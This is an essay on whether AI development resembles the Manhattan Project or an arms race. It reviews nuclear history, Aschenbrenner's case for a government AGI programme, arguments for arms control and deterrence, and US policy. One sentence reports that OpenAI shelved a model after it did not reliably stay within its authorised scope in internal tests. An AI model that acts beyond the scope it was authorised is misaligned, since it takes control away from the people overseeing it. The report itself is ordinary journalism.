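# Is AI Development an Arms Race Like the Manhattan Project? The Comparison, and the Case for a Transnational Body

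## What was the Manhattan Project, and what is an arms race?

The Manhattan Project was the secret programme in which the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Politicians, company heads and scholars often compare the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to it. Many of them also speak of an AI arms race, most often between the United States and China. People use the two phrases almost interchangeably, but they mean different things. The project was an organisation with a commander, a budget and a product, whereas an arms race is a pattern of behaviour between rivals. The project lasted about four years, and the nuclear arms race that followed it went on for decades.

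"Manhattan Project" has also become a loose figure of speech, often meaning only a large government investment. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein found that somebody called for a new one almost every week, for purposes such as cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements. Such phrases were rare in American books during the Cold War and began to spread only after the Soviet Union fell.

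### How the project worked

At first, American work on nuclear fission (the splitting of heavy atoms) was ordinary research on a small budget. The government spent about $15 million on it between 1939 and 1941, mainly to find out whether a bomb was feasible, according to Wellerstein's *The Manhattan Project*. By the summer of 1942 Vannevar Bush, head of the government's wartime science office, was confident enough to recommend a crash effort. President Roosevelt approved it, apparently without consulting anyone else. The Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District that August and named it after the location of its first offices, in New York. Leslie Groves, an army engineer who had helped build the Pentagon, soon took command. The army kept control until January 1947, when a civilian Atomic Energy Commission replaced it.

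Groves had one customer, the US government, and one product, a bomb the army could use before the war ended. Private firms did much of the work, but as contractors with no market to sell into. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman operated uranium plants, and DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors. The goal was also unusually clear. Martin and Halina point out in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that physicists had worked out the basic principles before 1942, and that after the first test everyone on the project knew they had succeeded.

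Scientists knew the principle of the bomb but still needed fuel for it. A uranium bomb needs the isotope uranium-235, which makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the project used three separation methods in sequence. A thermal plant raised the share of uranium-235 to 0.86%, a gaseous diffusion plant raised it to 23%, and electromagnetic plants raised it to an average of 84%. At Hanford, Washington, reactors turned the much more common uranium-238 into plutonium, which could also fuel a bomb.

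A laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons. In 1944 its scientists found that plutonium from reactors would go off too early in the simple design they had planned, which used a gun to fire one piece of fuel into another. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, reorganised the laboratory around a much harder method, implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. The implosion device exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT in the Trinity test of 16 July 1945. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

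Most of the money went into the fuel plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Of the $1.89 billion spent by the end of 1945, $1.19 billion went to Oak Ridge, $390 million to Hanford and only $74 million, or about 4%, to Los Alamos, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Other sources give different totals, largely because they use different end dates. A monthly table from a standard history, posted by a reader of Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), adds up to about $1.75 billion by the end of August 1945 and $2.19 billion by December 1946. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work* gives $2.2 billion "by the end of the war", but this appears to be the December 1946 total with the wrong date.

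In today's money, the Manhattan Project cost roughly $30 billion to $50 billion, depending on the price index used. Wellerstein, in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011), preferred the higher figures because the project was mostly construction, so an economy-wide price index suits it better than a consumer one. The sum was large but not unique even then. The B-29 bomber cost about $3 billion in 1945 dollars, and the atomic bomb took a little under 1% of U.S. war spending.

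Employment on the Manhattan Project peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, less than two years after the project began. The total number of people who worked on it was much higher because turnover was constant. Construction at Hanford, for example, lost and replaced about a fifth of its workforce each month. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people, or one American in every 250, had worked on the bomb by August 1945. Los Alamos, the focus of most popular accounts, had just over 2,500 workers at the end of the war. Oak Ridge alone used roughly 1% of the country's electricity.

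### Secrecy, and the allies inside it

Groves divided knowledge between sites and between people, so that each worker knew only what the job required. He called this compartmentalization "the very heart of security". Operators at Oak Ridge turned dials as readings changed, without knowing that they were separating uranium. Many employees learned what they had been making from radio news of Hiroshima, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The scientists disliked the system, and most wanted to exchange information freely. In a memo reproduced in Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, Oppenheimer looked for a compromise between free exchange and the strict division that Groves demanded.

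Secrecy also removed most political control. Bush told Roosevelt that defending the budget before a congressional committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", so the early money came from the president's discretionary funds. Bush estimated that the expanded programme would cost $400 million, and the final cost was five times that. Officials turned away members of Congress who asked questions, and later told a small group about the project so that it could pass the appropriations and keep colleagues quiet. Information still leaked, and the project's security staff opened more than 1,500 leak investigations, as Aftergood (2014) reported from a declassified volume of the project's own history.

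The United States had foreign partners in the project from the start. In 1941 a British committee concluded, based on calculations by the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, that a bomb was feasible, and a British envoy travelled to the United States to ask why nobody there was acting on the report. Wellerstein credits this advocacy with winning over sceptical American officials. The Americans then became reluctant to let British scientists into the project. The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 settled the dispute. The two governments agreed to pool their efforts, tell third parties nothing, and use the bomb only with each other's consent, as Andrew Brown recounts in *U.S.-UK Nuclear Cooperation After 50 Years*. Canada was also a partner; it had uranium and hosted a reactor project.

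Wellerstein (2012) notes in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* that most of the labour and money remained American, and that how far the partners should count as equals was disputed. Still, the Manhattan Project, the standard example of a national crash programme, rested on an agreement between governments, even if one purpose of that agreement was to keep everyone else out.

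### The German programme and the Soviet spies

Germany barely competed with the Allies to build an atomic bomb, although in the popular version the Allies beat Hitler to it. The German army reviewed the research in early 1942 and judged a bomb technically feasible, but too slow, costly and risky for a war that it expected to win soon. A small reactor programme continued, but according to Atomic Archive, the Germans were little nearer to a weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning. The Allies feared a German bomb until an intelligence mission investigated in 1944.

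The fear of a German bomb was sincere and, in 1942, reasonable. Scientists in Berlin had discovered fission, and Germany had been the centre of modern physics before the war. By late 1944 project officials were more or less convinced that Germany posed no atomic threat, but the work continued at full speed with Japan as the target. Wellerstein calls this mission creep and blames secrecy, which kept wartime policy in the hands of fewer than a dozen people. This history is awkward for anyone who treats the project as the model of a necessary race, because a mistaken belief about a rival helped launch it and the work continued after that belief was corrected.

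Although the Soviet Union was an ally, its spies obtained the bomb's design. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British delegation at Los Alamos, passed on detailed information about the weapon. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, supplied material that confirmed and supplemented it, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, added more. Gibson (2025), in *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*, adds a fourth Los Alamos spy, the army technician Oscar Seborer, whose role became public only in 2019. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was virtually identical in design to the Trinity device.

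It is harder to say how much the spying mattered. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, estimates that it brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. In an interview in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies*, the historian John Earl Haynes says the Soviets would have built a bomb anyway, but espionage let them do it with a fraction of the American time, money and manpower. The manpower claim looks doubtful, since Wellerstein cites estimates that the Soviet project used about 600,000 people, at least as many as the American one. Stolen designs can help a country avoid approaches that don't work, but it still has to build the production plants.

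### What counts as an arms race

For four years after Hiroshima, only the United States had the bomb, and it did not act as if it were in a race. The project's plants decayed and the weapons programme languished until the late 1940s, partly because officials assumed that their monopoly would last. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an attempt at international control, failed. The Soviet test ended the monopoly, and five months later President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. From then on, each side built weapons with the other's arsenal in mind. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even, a figure quoted in AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025).

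Scholars of international relations use "arms race" for this second story. *The Arms Race Phenomenon*, a 1971 article by the strategist Colin Gray, sets four conditions: two or more parties know they are adversaries, they shape their forces with an eye to how those forces would fare against the other side, they compete in the quantity or quality of arms, and the increases or improvements are rapid. *The Arms Dynamic in World Politics* (1998), by Barry Buzan and Eric Herring, is stricter about the last condition. It reserves the term for states competing flat out, or nearly so, and treats routine modernisation as maintenance of the military status quo. By either definition, two countries buying similar weapons are not necessarily in an arms race. The wartime project also fails Gray's test, since Germany was not building atomic weapons in response to anyone.

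The Americans thought they were in a technology race, in which rivals try to be the first to reach some capability, such as a weapon or a Moon landing. A technology race has an end point, at least in the minds of the participants, whereas an arms race can continue for as long as each side keeps responding to the other. In commercial competition, firms compete for customers, several can prosper at once, and a company that falls behind risks its revenue rather than its physical safety. One activity can belong to more than one of these categories, for instance when a company sells the same software to banks and to an army.

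Arms races often grow out of the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950. When one state takes steps to protect itself, it makes other states less safe, so they respond, and all of them may end up worse off even if none planned an attack. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. In a small example from the atomic programme, British and American physicists stopped publishing on fission, which kept their results from Germany. But a young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, noticed the silence and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to warn him of the danger.

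### The terms for AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Definitions vary, which matters when somebody announces that AGI has arrived or is near. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Martin and Halina complained in 2019 that researchers did not even agree on how they would recognise AGI. It has no obvious equivalent of the Trinity test, which showed in 1945 that the atomic bomb worked.

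AI Frontiers uses "superintelligence" to mean systems that vastly exceed human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Since September 2026, the US government has also used "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so in an official American document the term may refer to much more ordinary AI.

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The group changes as new models appear. All of them depend on compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply for training and running models. Compute is physical equipment that sits in data centres, uses a lot of electricity and is expensive, which is one reason people compare it to enriched uranium.

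### Three claims in one comparison

People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI are usually making three claims: that AI resembles the atomic bomb in its power or in how people have to build it, that states are racing to get it, and that they should race.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can hold while another fails. The atomic bomb proved as powerful as its advocates had hoped, but Germany was not racing to build it. Martin and Halina reject most of the resemblance between AI and the bomb, yet accept that several governments want AI for military power. The commentary in AI Frontiers takes seriously the idea that superintelligence could give its owner a decisive military advantage, and argues that the United States should therefore not race, because a nuclear-armed rival that believed this would have a reason to attack the project before it was finished. Wellerstein would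 reserve a new Manhattan Project for threats comparable to the fear of a Nazi atomic bomb. That standard is demanding, and applying it depends on knowing what the rival is doing, which the Americans did not know in 1942.

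## Who says AI needs a Manhattan Project, and why?

On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to study relations between the two countries, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission's annual report made 32 recommendations, according to the news site MeriTalk, and this one was at the top of the list. The Commission set a higher bar for AGI than most definitions do, describing it as systems that are at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

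The Commission asked Congress to give the executive branch money and authority for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted Congress to tell the secretary of defense to give AI equipment and services a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement. According to Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, that rating would put the government first in line for Nvidia chips, electrical transformers and anything else the programme needed, but would not let it seize private assets. The Commission named no budget, but Hyperdimensional thought the programme could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

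The Commission gave very little evidence for any of this. The journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence "threadbare". The report runs to nearly 800 pages and has a detailed section on AI competition with China, yet Hyperdimensional found no mention of AGI or the Manhattan Project outside the recommendation itself. The Commission also did not discuss who would lead the programme, whether the companies would have to merge, or whether their many foreign employees could work on it. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that the Commission judged the two countries "neck and neck" across critical technologies overall, with the United States ahead in AI models.

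Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, explained his reasoning further in an interview with Axios, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised many Americans with its progress. He said the United States should assume that China could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. Asked whether people might lose control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. American officials reasoned about Germany in much the same way in 1942. Acting on a guess about a rival makes sense if coming second would be a catastrophe and going first is fairly safe, so those two assumptions need the most support.

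### The argument in five steps

Leopold Aschenbrenner had tried to supply that support five months earlier. OpenAI had fired him from its safety research staff, and in June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. He also founded an investment fund for AGI, as The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes, so he has a financial interest in the subject. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, which includes a proposal for a coalition of democracies. Aschenbrenner's case is the more complete of the two, and it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

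1. AGI is near.
2. AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, which gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage.
3. An authoritarian rival, China, will pursue it and is able to compete.
4. While the race is close, neither side can trust an agreement to hold back.
5. So the democracies should get there first, and by a wide margin.

Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", by which he meant millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He thought it could arrive as soon as 2026 but added that "it could take much longer", according to Next Big Idea Club's *The Dawn of Superintelligence Is Within Reach, and It May Be Good*.

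Aschenbrenner expects those copies to take over AI research first, so that each generation of systems builds a better one within months, a process he calls an intelligence explosion. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would then work on weapons and make a century of military progress in under a decade. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on China, he uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours and killed 292 coalition soldiers and between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He doesn't think nuclear weapons would protect the side that was behind, because better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could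 sabotage launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile.

He conceded in 2024 that Chinese models were at best as good as those of second-tier American companies. But he worried that once China's leaders took AGI seriously, the country could "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". Huawei's best AI chip gave a third to half as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's, but he thought a determined state could pay the difference. He expected electricity to be scarcer than chips for the largest data centres, and over the previous decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. American companies had better algorithms, but their security was so poor that he thought China could easily steal them. He also thought that losing to a dictatorship would be permanent, because a ruler with robot police and soldiers would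 never need to fear a coup or a revolt.

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments that feared superintelligence would also see that falling a few months behind could leave them behind for good. Arms control in the 1980s was stable, he says, because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a country that secretly built more would have gained little. A world with no warheads would be much less stable, because the first country to break the agreement could dominate the rest. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, an AI treaty would be unstable for the same reason.

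Aschenbrenner does want an agreement with China eventually, once the United States is clearly going to win. The United States would then offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting rules on safety and non-proliferation. He also wants a long lead for safety reasons. A country two years ahead, he argues, could pause for six months to make sure that it controlled its own systems, which a country two months ahead would not dare to do. He is as worried about a close race as many of his critics are, and he wants speed mainly to avoid one.

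In *IV. The Project* he predicts some form of government AGI programme by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The arrangement might look more like the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing than like nationalisation. He would also make the programme less secret than the Manhattan Project by telling Congress about it and perhaps having the Senate confirm its leaders. Much of the chapter is advocacy, although he describes it as a forecast rather than a recommendation. He argues that start-ups cannot keep out Chinese spies and that no chief executive should command something as dangerous as a nuclear arsenal.

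Amodei proposed an "entente", an alliance of democracies against autocratic rivals. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* reads him as hoping that AI might secure the long-term hegemony of Western democracies. In May 2026 his company, Anthropic, restated the main point in *2028 AI Leadership*, arguing that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI and that the most important thing is not to help China catch up. Four months later, Amodei was also calling for the industry to slow down.

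A writer in *Current Affairs* called the proposal's view of international relations "shockingly simplistic", with good democracies on one side and bad autocracies on the other, and objected to handing such power to the American military. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark called the strategy fundamentally flawed and said it was against America's own security interests, whatever one thinks of its ethics.

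### What would show the premises false

The four premises are claims about the world, so evidence can count against them. To accept the conclusion, one also has to prefer an American-led victory to the alternatives and believe that racing would produce the wide lead Aschenbrenner wants.

The timing is the easiest part to check because he predicted superintelligence by 2030 at the latest. Early critics doubted the whole forecast. Kannegieter (2024), writing in Lawfare, said that it rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Hyperdimensional objected that the "scaling laws" behind such forecasts show that larger models trained on more data get better at predicting text, at a rapidly rising cost for each improvement, but not that better prediction leads to brilliant insights. Since those 2024 criticisms, the forecast has held up better than they suggested. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a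 personal scorecard that Dubach published in May 2026, found that most of the technology and infrastructure predictions he examined had come true, gained support or were on track. If 2030 passes without superintelligence, the schedule will have failed, though a version of the argument with a slower timeline could survive.

Aschenbrenner's political predictions had not come true by the same date. Dubach found no merger of the companies, no trillions from Congress and no coordinated coalition of democracies, and the United States had loosened its export controls. These predictions make up most of what Aschenbrenner meant by a Manhattan Project, but some of their deadlines run to 2028 or later, so it is too early to call them wrong.

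The claim about decisive advantage is harder to test before superintelligence exists, and by then it would be too late, but parts of it can be studied now. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that nuclear command systems can run without any connection to outside networks, and that an attempt to disable every launcher at once would probably miss some, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads to fire in retaliation. If that is right, a lead in AI would not let one nuclear power dictate to another. Hyperdimensional compares AI to electricity, which armies cannot do without but which never won a war for whoever got it first. If AI turned out to work the same way, the claim would also be wrong.

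The premise about China is that it can compete and will try to. Aschenbrenner argues at length that it can, but he writes that he does not know the Chinese leadership's intentions and prefers to assume an all-out effort. Chinese budgets and policies that put ordinary uses of AI ahead of AGI would count against that assumption.

His case against treaties depends heavily on the assumption that a small lead in AI would be decisive. If a lead of a few months is worth little, a country that cheats gains little, and an agreement becomes easier to keep. Good inspection would also help, since it could expose a secret programme before it gave the cheater an advantage.

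Racing might not produce a wide lead. An American crash programme could prompt China to start its own, which would make the race closer. The United States also might not win a contest between governments. Hyperdimensional quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought that China could build a gigawatt data centre in about six months and put a million chips in it, but that it had not yet tried to centralise its efforts. Keeping the work secret would be difficult too, because, as *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) points out, American data centres rely on Chinese-made components that spies could tamper with.

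### The arms race as an argument for arms control

Some people who call AI an arms race want to end it. The historian Niall Ferguson titled a June 2026 article *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*. He argued for an early agreement with China in a longer paper from the same week, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. He sees two races with almost no controls, one among a few American companies and one between the United States and China.

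Ferguson accepts much of Aschenbrenner's picture. He thinks AI could become a weapon of mass destruction and that the United States will probably reach superintelligence first. But he thinks the American lead is itself dangerous. He compares 2026 to the years of the American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949. Anthropic had just developed Mythos, a model that could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, and China had nothing like it. Anthropic also wanted American policy to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. Ferguson argues that Chinese leaders could reasonably fear an American cyberattack and decide to act before one came. The obvious target would be Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. China might not need to invade, since it could claim the right to collect customs duties there and challenge the United States to resist.

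He therefore wants the two governments to use their joint dominance in AI to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as the nuclear powers did with the bomb in the 1960s. He also wants the companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more capable models to the public.

Aschenbrenner and Ferguson both expect China to negotiate while it is behind, though Ferguson acknowledges that Soviet leaders would not seriously discuss limits until they had caught up. He thinks China's position is different because its weakness exposes it to attack, but the Soviet Union was also exposed in the late 1940s. Aschenbrenner would wait to make China an offer until victory was certain, while Ferguson thinks waiting could start a war.

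The nuclear comparison can also support a strategy of deterrence. In a paper that the Center for AI Safety summarises, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states threaten to sabotage the projects of any state that seeks AI dominance. They also propose investing in American chip-making and controlling the spread of dangerous AI. So people who compare AI to nuclear weapons may want a crash programme, a treaty or mutual deterrence.

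### What the US government adopted

The Trump administration adopted the language of a race but had not started an AGI crash programme by the time of Dubach's scorecard. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 prioritised AI for science and the national laboratories' AI capabilities, according to AI Law Wiki's *Launching the Genesis Mission*. The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) praises the plan for trying to make the whole country hospitable to rapid experimentation and deployment. It describes a technology race with a large commercial element, in which it expects the winner to be whoever innovates and gets other countries to adopt its technology fastest.

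On 24 November 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), which calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". A White House press release about the order named the Apollo programme as the inspiration instead. The mission's stated goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

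In practice, the order puts the Department of Energy in charge of a shared computing platform for science, which combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data. Researchers are meant to use it to train AI models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments. The order gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 challenges in fields such as biotechnology, fusion and semiconductors. It also set a goal of demonstrating the platform on at least one of them within 270 days, by August 2026.

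The White House text doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It specifies no budget and makes the work depend on the funds Congress provides. It also doesn't merge any companies or give AI a DX rating. Unlike Groves's contractors, businesses take part through research partnerships, with rules for who owns and can sell the results. Trump also told his science adviser to look for opportunities to collaborate with other countries.

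## How far does AI development resemble the atomic bomb programme?

In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) cites this as one sign that the nuclear comparison has prevailed over dozens of others, including electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials. She thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Some parts of the comparison are much more accurate than others.

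| Feature | Manhattan Project | AI development in 2026 | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Hid its existence from the public and most of Congress | Companies and products are public; many methods and some models are not | Partial |
| Ownership | The US government, with private firms as contractors | Private companies, using their own cash and investors' money | Weak |
| Purpose | One weapon, for use in one war | General-purpose software with civilian and military uses | Weak |
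| Customer | The US government | Consumers, businesses and governments | Weak |
| Physical inputs | Uranium-235 and plutonium; the whole project cost $30–50 billion in today's money | Advanced chips, data centres and electricity; four US companies planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 | Fairly strong |
| Spread | Slow, since a stolen design still required fuel plants | Fast, once a developer releases a model for download | Very weak |

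### Secrecy

Roosevelt's officials kept the existence of the Manhattan Project secret and hid its budget from most of Congress. AI companies, by contrast, advertise, and they sell most of their models to the public. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic filed plans to sell its shares to the public, at a valuation that could approach $1 trillion, according to the editors' introduction to Ferguson's article. Selling shares to the public would require it to publish its accounts.

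The companies are much less open about their methods. Aschenbrenner's fear that China will steal American algorithms makes sense only because the companies keep the best ones secret. They sometimes withhold whole models too. In October 2026 The Next Web reported, in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, that outsiders could read the results but not use the system that produced them. About a week earlier, OpenAI had shelved the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

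AI also differs from the bomb in that companies often know more about it than government officials do. In the 1940s, a few American officials knew about the bomb and kept it secret from everyone else. *Going Nuclear?* (Backovsky and Bryson, 2023) describes the Global Partnership for AI, an intergovernmental body that Canada and France proposed. At least a few of its expert advisers thought it existed to help governments negotiate effectively with corporations, which understood the technology better and did not take governments seriously.

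The introduction to Ferguson's article also reports that on 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking some AI companies to let the government review powerful new models 30 days before releasing them. Groves, by contrast, never had to ask the Manhattan Project's contractors for access to the bomb. A review that depends on a public release would also miss any model that its developer uses only in-house.

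The wartime record offers little support for making AI development more secret, which some people favour mainly to protect an American lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which concern secrecy. Katja Grace studied the physicist Leo Szilard, who urged his colleagues to keep fission research quiet before the bomb existed, and found that he had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord studied Soviet spying and concluded that an AI project as well guarded as Los Alamos would still leak its key ideas at a similar rate, leaving rivals close behind.

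Ord was arguing against the idea that researchers could leave safety work until just before powerful AI arrived. If rivals are close, there will be very little time for it. The same finding is also a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of a long lead on safety. Ord is generalising from a single programme, but theft could easily matter more for AI than it did for the bomb. A stolen bomb design was useless without plants to make the fuel, whereas someone who copied a trained model would have the finished product and need only the chips to run it.

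Secrecy also does harm inside the country that imposes it. Zaidi and Dafoe, in another of the works that Hatz reviewed, argue that it can badly damage an organisation's ability to deliberate and the trust that cooperation needs. Their argument is consistent with Wellerstein's view that wartime secrecy caused the mission creep.

For now, AI companies are open about the fact that they are building models, but they hide how they build them and sometimes what they have built. This could change. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, argue that research may reach a point where the remaining steps to AGI are clear enough that a Manhattan-style effort could greatly speed them up. If governments believed research had reached that point, their interest in openness and international cooperation could fall suddenly.

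### Ownership and money

The US government owned the Manhattan Project, whereas private companies own most of the important work in AI. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. The Genesis Mission was presented with comparisons to the Manhattan Project, but American companies still own their models.

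AI expertise is scattered among companies with different aims and incentives, which Martin and Halina contrast with the atomic bomb programme. Refugees from central Europe joined a rising generation of American physicists during the 1930s, and the war then let the government put most of the relevant people to work on one goal. Martin and Halina expect that many advocates of AI would be aghast if the government took experts from their jobs and shut them away in a remote laboratory. Aschenbrenner forecasts that a few hundred leading researchers will move to a secure site, which assumes that they would agree to go.

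The historian Adam Tooze thinks the decisive difference between AI development and the Manhattan Project is how AI makes money and who pays for it. In a *Financial Times* column, which he summarised in *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026), he describes the Manhattan Project as a model of state industrial policy that began an era of government-funded research at large universities. AI grew out of search engines and advertising algorithms in Silicon Valley, after much of the money for research had moved from the public sector to the private one. Technology companies first paid for it from their own large cash reserves, then turned to Wall Street as they competed to build ever larger systems. As a result, a technology that could affect everyone now depends on what Tooze calls "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering".

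AI companies are spending far more than the Manhattan Project did. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' planned capital spending for that year at about $725 billion. That single year's spending is about 15 to 24 times the cost of the whole Manhattan Project in today's money. The figure overstates spending on AI because it includes ordinary cloud computing and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. It is also split between companies building competing systems, whereas the Manhattan Project was a single programme. But even a tenth of the total would exceed the Manhattan Project's cost.

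In 2019 Martin and Halina thought that only a wealthy state could pay for a technical project as large as the Manhattan Project, and probably only in wartime. Their example was the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993 when its cost had reached $12 billion. They may still be right about governments in peacetime, but companies have since paid for projects on that scale.

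The nuclear arms race that followed the project may be a better comparison for AI spending. Tooze cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars, an average of just under $100 billion a year. Prices have roughly doubled since the 1990s, so that average is roughly $200 billion in today's dollars. The four companies planned to spend more than three times as much in 2026.

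The nuclear arms race was also less purely governmental than the wartime project. Much of the $5.5 trillion went to private contractors, who, as Tooze notes, tried to keep Washington's foreign-policy establishment alarmed so that the spending would continue. Today's mixture of profit and national security in AI resembles the nuclear programme of the 1950s and afterwards more than that of 1942.

Private finance may also make AI harder to stop. Tooze reports Esteban Actis's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have hurt the American economy, whereas Actis expects that braking the AI boom in 2026 would bring it down. But nobody knows how large the damage would be, and private money can disappear faster than public money. Investors could end the AI boom if they lost confidence, while nobody outside the government could have ended the bomb project. A programme can also continue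 without shareholders, as the Manhattan Project did after the fear of a German bomb had passed.

The owners' interests also make people doubt their warnings. Tooze writes that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke of existential risk and called for a slower pace, many people immediately suspected them of wanting rules that would protect their market position. He thinks a headline about missile makers clashing with Wall Street over nuclear safety would have been too strange even for Stanley Kubrick, the director of *Dr. Strangelove*. Suspicion of the AI executives' motives is reasonable, but it does not show that their warnings are false.

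Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison useful on one point, the power held by individual decision-makers. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and members of Congress have proposed laws to limit that power. Some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide. Unlike the president, the heads of AI companies are not elected, but they too make decisions alone or nearly alone about releasing models that could harm millions of people. The harm would come later and less directly than from a missile, through people who misused the model.

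### Purpose and customer

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) gives three reasons to reject the nuclear comparison, the first being that AI has thousands of uses while the atomic bomb had one. Splitting the atom also produces electricity, but nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and weapons have always mattered more in international politics. AI is what economists call a general-purpose technology, one that can be useful in almost every industry. Horowitz and Kahn expect even armed forces to use it mostly for things like helping officers make decisions, rather than in weapons.

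Martin and Halina compare AI to the electrical grid instead. The grid began in the private sector and grew piece by piece, while people argued over its form and who should control it. It could work on a large scale only after governments regulated it. The grid is a duller comparison than the atomic bomb, which they think is one reason people avoid it.

Backovsky and Bryson reply that critics make nuclear technology sound narrower than it is. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear sites, deals with energy, medicine, agriculture and law enforcement. Backovsky and Bryson accept that the two technologies differ, but doubt that the differences matter as much for governance as critics believe. This is a fair defence of the IAEA as a possible model, but it gives less support to the comparison with the Manhattan Project, whose aim was to build a bomb.

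AI's many uses do not make it less dangerous, and they make its dangerous uses harder to separate from the harmless ones. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors can check for those two activities. Klyman and Piliero argue that AI has no similarly clear boundary between civilian and dangerous uses. A system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and a program that writes bulk emails for a business could write disinformation just as easily.

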